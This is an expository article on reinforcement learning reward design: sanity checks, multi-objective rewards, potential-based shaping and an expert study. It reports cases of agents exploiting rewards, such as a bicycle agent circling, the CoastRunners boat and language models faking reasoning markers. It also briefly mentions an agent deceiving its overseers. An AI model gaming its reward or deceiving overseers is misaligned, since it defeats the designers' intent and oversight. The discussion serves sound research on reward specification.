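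A reward function can rank these two trips correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. Say a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the other 10 percent averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car. The break-even point is the completion rate p at which

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

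which gives p = 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even point for each of the nine reward functions and converted it into kilometres per crash. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, which, as they note, nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

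These comparisons are part of a set of eight sanity checks for reward functions. Knox and colleagues treat failure on the first four in the table as a definite problem and failure on the rest as a warning.

| What the check looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Rewards for driving in a certain way, as opposed to rewards for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| A ranking of trips that people would reject | 7 of 9 |
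| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 |
| A loophole that trained agents exploit | No blatant case, but one car kept to the middle of the track because the reward paid it to |
| A missing component | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Two components that measure the same outcome | No count; a crash penalty and a repair bill can charge twice for one dent |
| A reward tuned by watching what agents learn from it | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
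| An incomplete published description of the task | 9 of 10 |

One reason to keep crash penalties mild is that harsh ones may stall learning. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small crash penalty that rises in stages to its true value. The true value should stay fixed during training, since it describes the task, not the car's current skill. They leave it to later work to show that these methods are practical.

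They also suggest setting the true value by pricing every component in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. This works less well for components without an agreed price, such as the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes late, even if nothing happens, or breaking the law, where the penalties range from fines to time in prison.

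### A compromise that no weights select

Sometimes no set of weights gives the right result. Suppose a robot delivers medicine to two patients, Anna and Ben, and has three routes. One brings Anna ten doses and Ben none, and another brings Ben ten and Anna none. The third visits both but leaves time for only four doses each. If Anna's doses have a weight of a and Ben's a weight of b, neither of them negative, the routes score 10a, 10b and 4(a + b). The larger weight is at least half of a + b, so one of the one-sided routes always scores at least 5(a + b), and the shared route never wins.

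Yet the shared route is a real compromise, because neither of the others is better for both patients. Economists call the set of such options, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, the Pareto front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no weighted sum favours an option where the front curves inwards, as it does here. If the robot could deliver six doses to each patient on the shared route, equal weights would select it. It can deliver only four, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 send it to one patient every day, and swapping them sends it to the other. A designer who adjusted the weights gradually would see the robot switch from one patient to the other without ever taking the shared route.

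The robot could instead toss a coin each morning to decide whom to visit. In the long run, each patient would get an average of five doses a day, which is better than four. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the average is what matters. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, distinguishes getting the best average outcome over many runs from getting a good outcome in each run. The coin is better than the shared route if the patients can store their medicine, but if each of them needs three doses every day, it leaves one of them without treatment every day.

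People sometimes prefer a gamble to a certain outcome that is equal on average. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for distance covered would give both taxis the same average score, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels.

A weighted sum does not lead the delivery robot to toss the coin, either. With equal weights, tossing the coin earns as much as visiting Anna every day, and with unequal weights it earns less than always visiting the favoured patient. Designers who want the robot to randomise have to build that in separately.

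### What a single reward can express

Adding aims together is only one way to combine them, so a broader question is whether another reward function could do better. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this holds. They describe a goal as preferences between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries over such histories. A single reward can represent the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

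Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries, even if it ranks them as equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity means that if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two must be as good as getting the banana for sure.

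These four conditions guarantee a score for every complete history. Designers could make the reward at each step equal to the change in the score, but that reward might depend on everything the agent had done. The remaining condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, allows designers to compute the reward from the latest step alone. Under this condition, putting the same step before each of two histories either leaves the preference between them unchanged or shrinks it by a factor between 0 and 1, but never reverses it. The factor may depend on the step, and it serves as the discount factor.

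Ordinary wishes can break this condition. Suppose a robot visits the hall and then the kitchen, and its owner wants one room mopped and the other swept but does not care which. Whether the robot should mop the kitchen depends on what it did in the hall, so a reward that depends only on the current room and action cannot express this wish. Between them, the two acceptable plans mop each room once and sweep each room once. So do the two unacceptable plans, mopping both rooms and sweeping both. The two pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

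The example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on earlier steps. The paper shows that such a reward also cannot express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid when the agent is free to choose the direction. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in very small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these sets, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases.

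Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a full description of the environment, which seriously limits its use for hard-wired rewards. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. Designers who fix the reward before they know where the agent will work may therefore have no suitable reward to choose.

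Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. They prove that if a single Markov reward can combine several components to this standard, a weighted sum of the components can do it too. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes several natural aims:

- putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties
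- making the worst-scoring aim as good as possible
- meeting as many separate targets as possible
- maximising speed once safety has reached a set level

Caution about risk is also hard to express in a reward. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this kind of caution about money with a curve that flattens out, so that the second million adds less value than the first. Skalse and Abate prove that designers cannot, in general, replace a reward with another whose total follows such a curve. Their proof covers discount factors of 0.5 or more, which includes nearly all practical cases, but it requires the new reward to work for every conceivable history. A suitable reward may exist in an environment where many histories are impossible.

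Bowling and colleagues show with an example why caution needs memory. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Designers who strongly dislike variation want it to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. An agent that has forgotten the first number cannot do this.

Skalse and Abate's other class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A robot can obey this instruction without ever going back, as long as it does not lock itself out. Designers who know the building could list every spot with a way back and penalise the robot for going anywhere else, but the list would be wrong in another building.

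How much these results matter depends on what designers need from a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best one. The designers of the delivery robot could reward it for each move along the shared route. But they would have to know the route already, which was also the drawback of Everitt and colleagues' history-based reward. Skalse and Abate defend their higher standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

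### "Reward is enough"

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single numerical reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or set up a company. The paper describes methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and maximising one reward as the general problem.

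Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is just a list of rewards with one entry. They also find the pebble collector worrying because it closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A reward for collecting pebbles might well produce a very capable agent, even though it leaves out most of what people want. Proofs about what rewards can express therefore do not refute the claim that maximising a reward could produce intelligence. They do count against a supporting claim in *Reward is enough*, that a single reward can represent aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate's results imply that this is not true in general unless the agent's state also records the reward it has already received.

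Some of Vamplew and colleagues' evidence is also weak. They observe that food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry, and conclude that no single signal could combine an animal's aims. This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a single reward could give food more weight when the animal is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state. A list of rewards also wouldn't restrain the pebble collector unless someone had included harm to people in the list.

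Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about practical matters. People disagree about priorities and change them, and designers are unlikely to set them correctly the first time. An agent that has learned how its options score on each aim separately can switch to new priorities almost at once. After an accident, its overseers can see which aim it sacrificed and what it would have done under a different trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might still deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complicated for them to follow.

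### Limits, separate scores and memory

There are several alternatives to a fixed weighted sum. Roy's thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses constraints for one group of tasks and separate objectives for another. Roy finds no universal solution and advises choosing tools to suit each application.

A constraint replaces a weight with a limit. Designers might ask for the fastest driving that causes no more than one crash per million kilometres. They then have to decide how many crashes they will accept instead of how many kilometres a crash is worth, and that choice is easier to discuss with a regulator. A limit can also select compromises that weights miss. If the delivery robot has to bring Ben at least four doses and should otherwise bring Anna as many as it can, the shared route is the best of the three. Many training methods for such problems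 still use a penalty weight internally, but they automatically raise it while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it while the agent is within the limit.

The designers also have to say whether the limit applies to each run or only to the average. If Ben needs four doses on average, the robot can visit Anna on 60 percent of days and Ben on the other 40 percent. Anna averages six doses and Ben four, which is better on average than the shared route but leaves Ben with nothing on most days.

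Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also break the independence condition. For example, a cleaning robot may be allowed at most ten minutes of noise a day on average. Its thorough programme cleans ten rooms a day and makes 20 minutes of noise, while its gentle programme cleans five rooms and makes ten minutes. The owner has to rank the gentle programme higher because the thorough one exceeds the limit. If the robot rests every other day, however, the thorough programme averages five rooms and ten minutes of noise, and the gentle one averages only two and a half rooms. The owner now ranks the thorough programme higher because it cleans more and is within the limit, even though the same rest days were added to both programmes. An owner who cares about noise only on average might see nothing wrong with this, but no single reward of the kind Bowling and colleagues describe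 can represent these preferences.

A limit also provides no incentive to do better than it requires. If two cars both meet a safety limit, the slightly faster one ranks higher, even if it crashes once every million kilometres and the other only once every two million.

Designers can also keep the components separate and give the agent a list of numbers, called a vector reward. The agent can then learn a range of policies, and its operators can choose among them afterwards by any rule they like. If the price of fuel goes up, they can choose again without retraining the agent. Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train directly on many kinds of rule that are not weighted sums, by repeatedly adjusting the policy to improve the combined score. The combined score has to change smoothly as the component scores change, which excludes a hard threshold.

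But somebody still has to choose the rule. Knox and colleagues point out that operators usually have to decide how to combine the components before the car can drive, so most of Knox and colleagues' sanity checks apply to that choice too. Learning also becomes less reliable. Ding tested methods that estimate the value of each action, using a small problem called Space Traders in which outcomes are partly random and the rule is not a weighted sum. A redesigned reward helped the standard method there but was not enough for more general problems. Adding statistics from earlier runs also improved on the standard method, but it still sometimes missed the best policy. Treating whole courses of action as single choices was guaranteed to find the best policy, but this does not scale to complex problems.

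An owner who wants one room mopped and the other swept needs a reward that depends on what has already happened, which neither limits nor separate scores provide. Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, supply the necessary memory. A reward machine is a small program with a fixed set of internal states. Certain events move it from one state to another, and its current state determines what it rewards. Here it starts in a waiting state. If the robot mops the hall, the machine moves to a state that rewards sweeping the kitchen, and if the robot sweeps the hall, it moves to one that rewards mopping the kitchen. The agent must observe the machine's state as well as the room it is in. The reward then depends only on the present situation again, and ordinary learning methods work.

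However, the machine needs a reliable way to detect events. If it registers a mopped hall when the robot has only splashed water in front of the camera, it will still move to the next state. The number of states can also grow quickly. If the right action in the last room depended on which of ten earlier rooms the robot had mopped and which it had swept, the machine might need 1,024 states to keep track, and the robot would have to learn what to do in each.

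## Why do extra rewards meant to help change what the agent does?

A cleaning robot's owner cares about dirt, broken vases and wasted energy. Designers often also reward behaviour that has no value in itself, such as moving towards the kitchen, because an agent rewarded only for the final result may never learn anything.

Suppose a robot earns a point only for reaching its charging dock. The dock is 20 moves away, each move can go in four directions, and any wrong move ends the attempt. An untrained robot moving at random will succeed in about one attempt in a trillion. Until it succeeds, it gets no reward to learn from. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adds that even when a reward arrives after a long run of actions, it is hard to tell which actions led to it.

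In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only stacking, the arm never learned the task. When they added 0.25 points for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, it slowly learned to grasp. Another 0.125 points for bringing its fingers to the brick made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on the other one.

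### A bonus for getting closer

Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal worth 10 points, and its designers add 1 point for every step nearer and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8

Stepping forward and back for ever earns a point on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The agent earns more reward by pacing forever than by walking to its destination. Making it more patient widens the gap, since with a discount factor of 0.999 the walk is worth about 13 points and the pacing about 500.

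Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

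Popov and colleagues had three failures while choosing reward components. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down raises the point without lifting the brick.

They also trained an arm that held on to its brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With their published weights, a held brick earns 0.25 points per step and a stacked one earns 1. If placing the brick takes ten steps without reward, the arm loses 2.5 points, which it recovers after four steps with the bricks stacked. Stacking is still the best policy, but an arm that has never stacked a brick has only experienced losing points when it lets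 go.

An extra reward can do harm even when it doesn't change which policy is best. The bicycle bonus did change it, by making circling more rewarding than arriving, but the grasping reward may only have kept the arm from finding a better policy.

### Rewards that cancel out

The obvious repair for the bicycle is to deduct as much for riding away as the agent earns for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form this should take. The designers choose a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. For each move from a state s to a state s′, they then add the reward

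F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that every policy that was best before the addition is still best after it, and the other way round. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The same happens to every later potential except the last, and after n steps the sum is

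γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designers set the potential of its final state to zero. Either way, the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. They add the same amount to the return of every policy, so they cannot change which policy is best.

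If the potential is minus the number of steps remaining, the agent three steps from its goal earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3, or 1.02 points, for its first step forward and loses 0.97 for stepping back. Pacing back and forth forever now earns 3 points in total, the same as standing still. Walking to the goal earns 12.8 points, of which 3 come from the extra rewards and 9.8 from the goal itself.

Ng and colleagues also prove that if designers know nothing more about the task, any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward function by a positive number, may make a worse policy earn the most reward. Even a small constant can have this effect. If the agent gets 0.2 points for every step, it can collect 20 by staying away from the goal forever and only about 10.4 by walking there. Knox notes that adding a constant is safe only where all runs from a given state have the same length,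 which is usually not true of tasks that end in success or failure.

### Why the agent may still not learn

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the proof titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. But trained agents are rarely optimal, and the theorem does not determine which policy an agent will reach, or how soon. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a 2026 proposal to take potentials from a language model, warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by directing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

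A potential works as a hint about how promising each state is. Wiewiora proves this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for learners that estimate the return for each action in each state. With potential-based rewards, such a learner makes the same updates as it would without them if its estimates started at the values the potential suggests.

The best possible hint is the true value of each state. In the three-step example, the states one, two and three steps from the goal are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 points. If the potential is set to these values, every step on the direct route scores exactly 0, including the last, and a step back from the 9.9-point state to the 9.8-point state scores about −0.2. The agent could then tell a mistake from a correct move immediately. However, designers who had these values would already know how to solve the task, since the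 agent would only need to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

In practice they have to guess. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the guess matters. Their agent could see only a small area around itself and had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava that ended the attempt. They compared a reward for reaching the goal alone with several versions that added extra rewards. They ran each condition ten times and fixed their measures and statistical tests in advance.

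In the lava grid, the agent learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal than with the plain reward. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit, presumably because a straight line often leads away from the gap. Another test used a bonus that, like the bicycle's, rewarded moving toward the goal and deducted nothing for moving away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

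These results come from two small grids and one training method, but they illustrate the designer's difficulty. Straight-line distance is easy to compute but didn't help. The shortest paths did help, but they came from a complete map that the agent never saw. Designers who hard-wire a reward for robots that will clean strangers' flats have no such map.

Even with the better potential, a few agents with the narrower view got stuck in loops in the grid with the wall and never learned. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still. An agent that stays three steps from its goal earns 0.99 × (−3) + 3, or 0.03 points, at every step. This doesn't change the ranking of policies over a whole run, but it could still affect training, which works from single rewards and short stretches of them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the whole potential by a constant so that standing still brought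 a small penalty instead. The loops remained, so the reward for standing still can't alone explain them.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the benefit of a potential depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential by a suitable constant can increase this benefit. They confirmed this in grid worlds and two standard control problems. However, the shift can also reduce the reward for reaching the goal. If the designers add 3 to each potential in the three-step example, the agent loses 2 points on the last step into the goal, so it gets 8 for arriving instead of 10.

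Potential-based rewards can also make learning worse. In experiments with rules for safe behaviour, *RECREG* (2026) based the potential on the number of steps between stages of a rule. One learning method became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Another collapsed into the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different scheme, adapted from earlier work on repeating cycles of behaviour, improved learning with both methods.

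### How a run ends

Requiring the potential to be zero at the end of a run also has an awkward side effect. Suppose the agent starts beside a pit, and falling in ends the run. The fall raises the potential from −3 to 0 and so earns 3 points at once, while a step towards the goal earns 1.02. Over the whole run, falling in earns 3 points and reaching the goal earns 12.8, so falling in is never the best policy. But early in training, an agent may have fallen in many times and never reached the goal.

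Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause extra deaths, and the straight-line potential did more than double deaths in the lava early in training. In a simulation those deaths only waste time, but a robot learning in a real building could damage itself or something else.

Ignoring the requirement causes a different problem. Suppose a car's potential is the number of kilometres it has covered. If the potential keeps its value after a crash, a car that crashes after nine kilometres keeps nearly 9 points for progress. Setting the potential to zero at the crash takes those points back. When a time limit runs out, the task hasn't really ended, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential. After 324 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential.

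### Extra rewards without a guarantee

Many extra rewards do not have the potential-based form. The driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles and not straying into the oncoming lane. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with such rewards and report that none separated them from the true reward, used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the additions were safe. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward.

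The effect of a bonus depends partly on how often the agent can collect it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward code written by language models, warns that a bonus paid at every step can favour long runs and late finishes. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can't pile up like this, but it can still change which route earns the most reward. For example, a robot that gets 3 points for picking up a key may fetch it even when the door is already open.

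*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that every added shaping component gives the model something new to exploit. For example, a model rewarded for careful reasoning steps may insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning. The survey describes sparse rewards as harder to exploit because they give the model less to aim at, but acknowledges that they can reward a right answer reached for the wrong reasons.

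The survey offers this as a general argument and does not measure it. The number of reward components is only a rough guide to the danger, since the CoastRunners boat went wrong with just its game score as a reward, and a true potential-based reward cannot make a bad policy the best one. Still, anyone who adds five ordinary bonuses has to check each bonus and their combinations for loops.

Designers can sometimes help an agent without changing the reward. Popov and colleagues started some attempts from points partway through the task that a trained controller had reached. The arm then learned to stack with only the sparse reward for stacked bricks, after less than an hour's worth of practice on 16 simulated robots. This method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task. In a simpler version, the arm sometimes started with the brick already in its grip, but that was not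 enough for it to learn from the sparse reward.

Designers can also put their hints into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. Knox recounts that Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend this in their reinforcement learning textbook. Wiewiora showed that for simple learners it has the same effect as a potential. It is harder with large neural networks, because a designer can't directly set the value estimate for each state.

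When designers can't avoid extra rewards, Knox recommends writing the true reward function first and keeping any shaping rewards in a separate function. Designers can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping rewards. If the two functions were combined, designers would see only a rising score.

### Shaping that changes during training

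An extra reward that helps an agent early in training may be useless or misleading later, so many recent methods change the extra rewards as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of these methods. Some draw on human feedback, others on the agent's uncertainty or its own estimates of value.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can change without losing their guarantee. The proof requires each potential to be added to the sum once and subtracted once, so that the two cancel. They still cancel if the program subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on arriving there, but not if it revises the potential in between and subtracts the new number. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. A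 model that interprets images and text supplies the potential, and the method keeps improving it throughout training.

These guarantees can fail in real training systems. Many systems store past steps and learn from them again later, when the potential may have changed, and many rescale rewards during training. Bahrpeyma sets out conditions under which the guarantees still hold in such systems, but considers it unresolved how fast the rewards can change before learning becomes unstable. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which derives rewards from a language model's numerical representations of text, also warns that learned and changing bonuses can break the theorem's assumptions and bias the policy.

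Evidence that automatic potentials speed up learning is mixed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite 2025 work that used the agent's own value estimates as the potential. This helped learning in some environments and hurt it in others. The language-model proposal that includes a warning about bad potentials has no evidence yet on this point, because its pilot left out the shaping rewards to save computing time.

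A potential also puts a number on every possible move, which makes the finished reward hard for people to read and check. Devidze instead proposes a teacher program that picks a small set of informative rewards while keeping the best policy unchanged. A later version adjusts these rewards to what the learner can currently do. Both versions need a teacher that already knows the best policy, so they suit tutoring better than tasks nobody has solved. For unsolved tasks, he proposes an agent that designs its own extra rewards as it learns and gets bonuses for exploring.

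According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any ordinary reward into a potential-based one, but Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues' own method gradually reduces the extra rewards to zero by the end of training. This fits well with a hard-wired reward function, which can stay fixed and protected while the temporary rewards are kept outside it. But if the extra rewards never led the agent to the goal, removing them leaves it with the same sparse reward it couldn't learn from before.

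## How well do experts write reward functions in practice?

Many reinforcement learning researchers never write a reward function because, as Roy observes, most research uses established benchmarks that already have one. In a real application, someone has to write the reward function, and its quality can decide whether the project succeeds. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92 percent had used trial and error.

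### The working cycle

According to Knox, the designer usually writes a candidate reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and watches what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, the designer changes the reward function and trains again.

Testing each change to a reward function requires another training run. If a run takes a week and a cleaning robot's reward has three weights, trying every combination of ten values per weight would take 1,000 runs, or about 19 years on one set of machines. Designers therefore try a handful of candidates and keep the one that worked, usually after seeing it work with only one algorithm in one simulator.

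A reward function that works with one set of algorithm settings may not work with another. Self-driving software often acts ten times a second. Knox calculates that at this rate, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, while with 0.999 it would have to be nearly four minutes away to lose that much. A bonus for reaching the next town may therefore have to be much larger with the lower discount factor. Some algorithms also clip rewards, replacing any number outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 points becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a one-point bonus for arriving.

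Designers also tend to write rewards around the failures they have already seen. A designer who watches the robot knock over a vase will add a penalty for breaking things, but is unlikely to add one for vacuuming up earrings until there is an earring on the floor.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched experts go through this cycle on a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to return to the water to drink.

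The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The participants could have copied the score, with 0 for hungry and 1 for fed, and every available algorithm could have learned from that reward.

The 30 participants, from four American research universities, were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. After watching the first 12 struggle with a six-by-six grid, Booth and colleagues gave the rest a four-by-four one.

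Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and 97 percent of participants added shaping that the task did not need. 53 percent submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy directly for each reward function, so the errors came from the reward functions, not from a learning algorithm failing to maximise them. Of the 30 submitted functions, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible.

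| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 25, submitted | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 23, submitted | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 20, discarded | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Participant 20, submitted | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

Participant 25 ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 points for each of the nine steps to the food and 1 point for each of about ten meals, then loses 1 point for each of nine thirsty steps back. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns about 5 points, even allowing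 for an occasional thirsty step, and avoids the risk of becoming thirsty halfway to the food.

Most participants (83 percent) made remarks like Participant 25's, judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises that total. One of them, Participant 23, said it was a mistake to reward being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 points for it. When food and water were far apart, the best policy under that function was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

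Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their reward functions, meaning fitted them too closely to one algorithm or its settings. They took the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, and trained new agents on all of their functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded function did far better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With an algorithm called DDQN, the function that Participant 20 had discarded kept the agent fed for about 28 of every 200 steps during training, compared with about 0.2 of every 200 for the submitted function.

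The 68 percent figure is probably the weaker of the two main results. A participant counted as overfitting if any discarded function beat the submitted one by a wide margin with any of the three algorithms, so each participant had several chances to be counted. The figure also doesn't show that the submitted function was bad with the algorithm the participant chose.

A larger experiment without participants still supports the general point. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the real score. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate reshuffled the ranking almost completely. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the two most similar rankings scored 0.12. Chance differences between training runs would also lower these figures, but in the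 most extreme cases the differences between settings persisted over 1,000 further runs.

The study covers one toy task with a known score, and most of the participants were students with limited time. Professionals with more time might do better, but they usually have to write rewards with far more than four numbers, for tasks where nobody can compute the best policy to check the result.

### Twenty-one weights for Dota 2

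Some large hand-written rewards have nevertheless worked very well. OpenAI Five, which was trained with one, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, until one team destroys the ancient, the central building in the other's base. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per game, so a win gives little indication of which ones were good.

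*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 reward components. The team chose them at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Barracks | 6 | every hero |
| Towers, from the first tier to the fourth | 2.25, 3, 4.5 and 2.25 | every hero |
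| Shrine | 2.25 | every hero |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction | 5 | every hero |
| Unlocking stronger "mega" troops | 4 | every hero |
| Gaining the aegis, a special item | 5 | every hero |
| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | every hero |
| Own death | −1 | one hero |
| Change in own health, as a fraction | 2 | one hero |
| Change in mana (magic power), as a fraction | 0.75 | one hero |
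| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | one hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without the courier | 0.0006 | one hero |
| Each unit of experience | 0.002 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Striking the final blow on an enemy creature | −0.16 | one hero |
| Denying the enemy such a blow | 0.15 | one hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | one hero |

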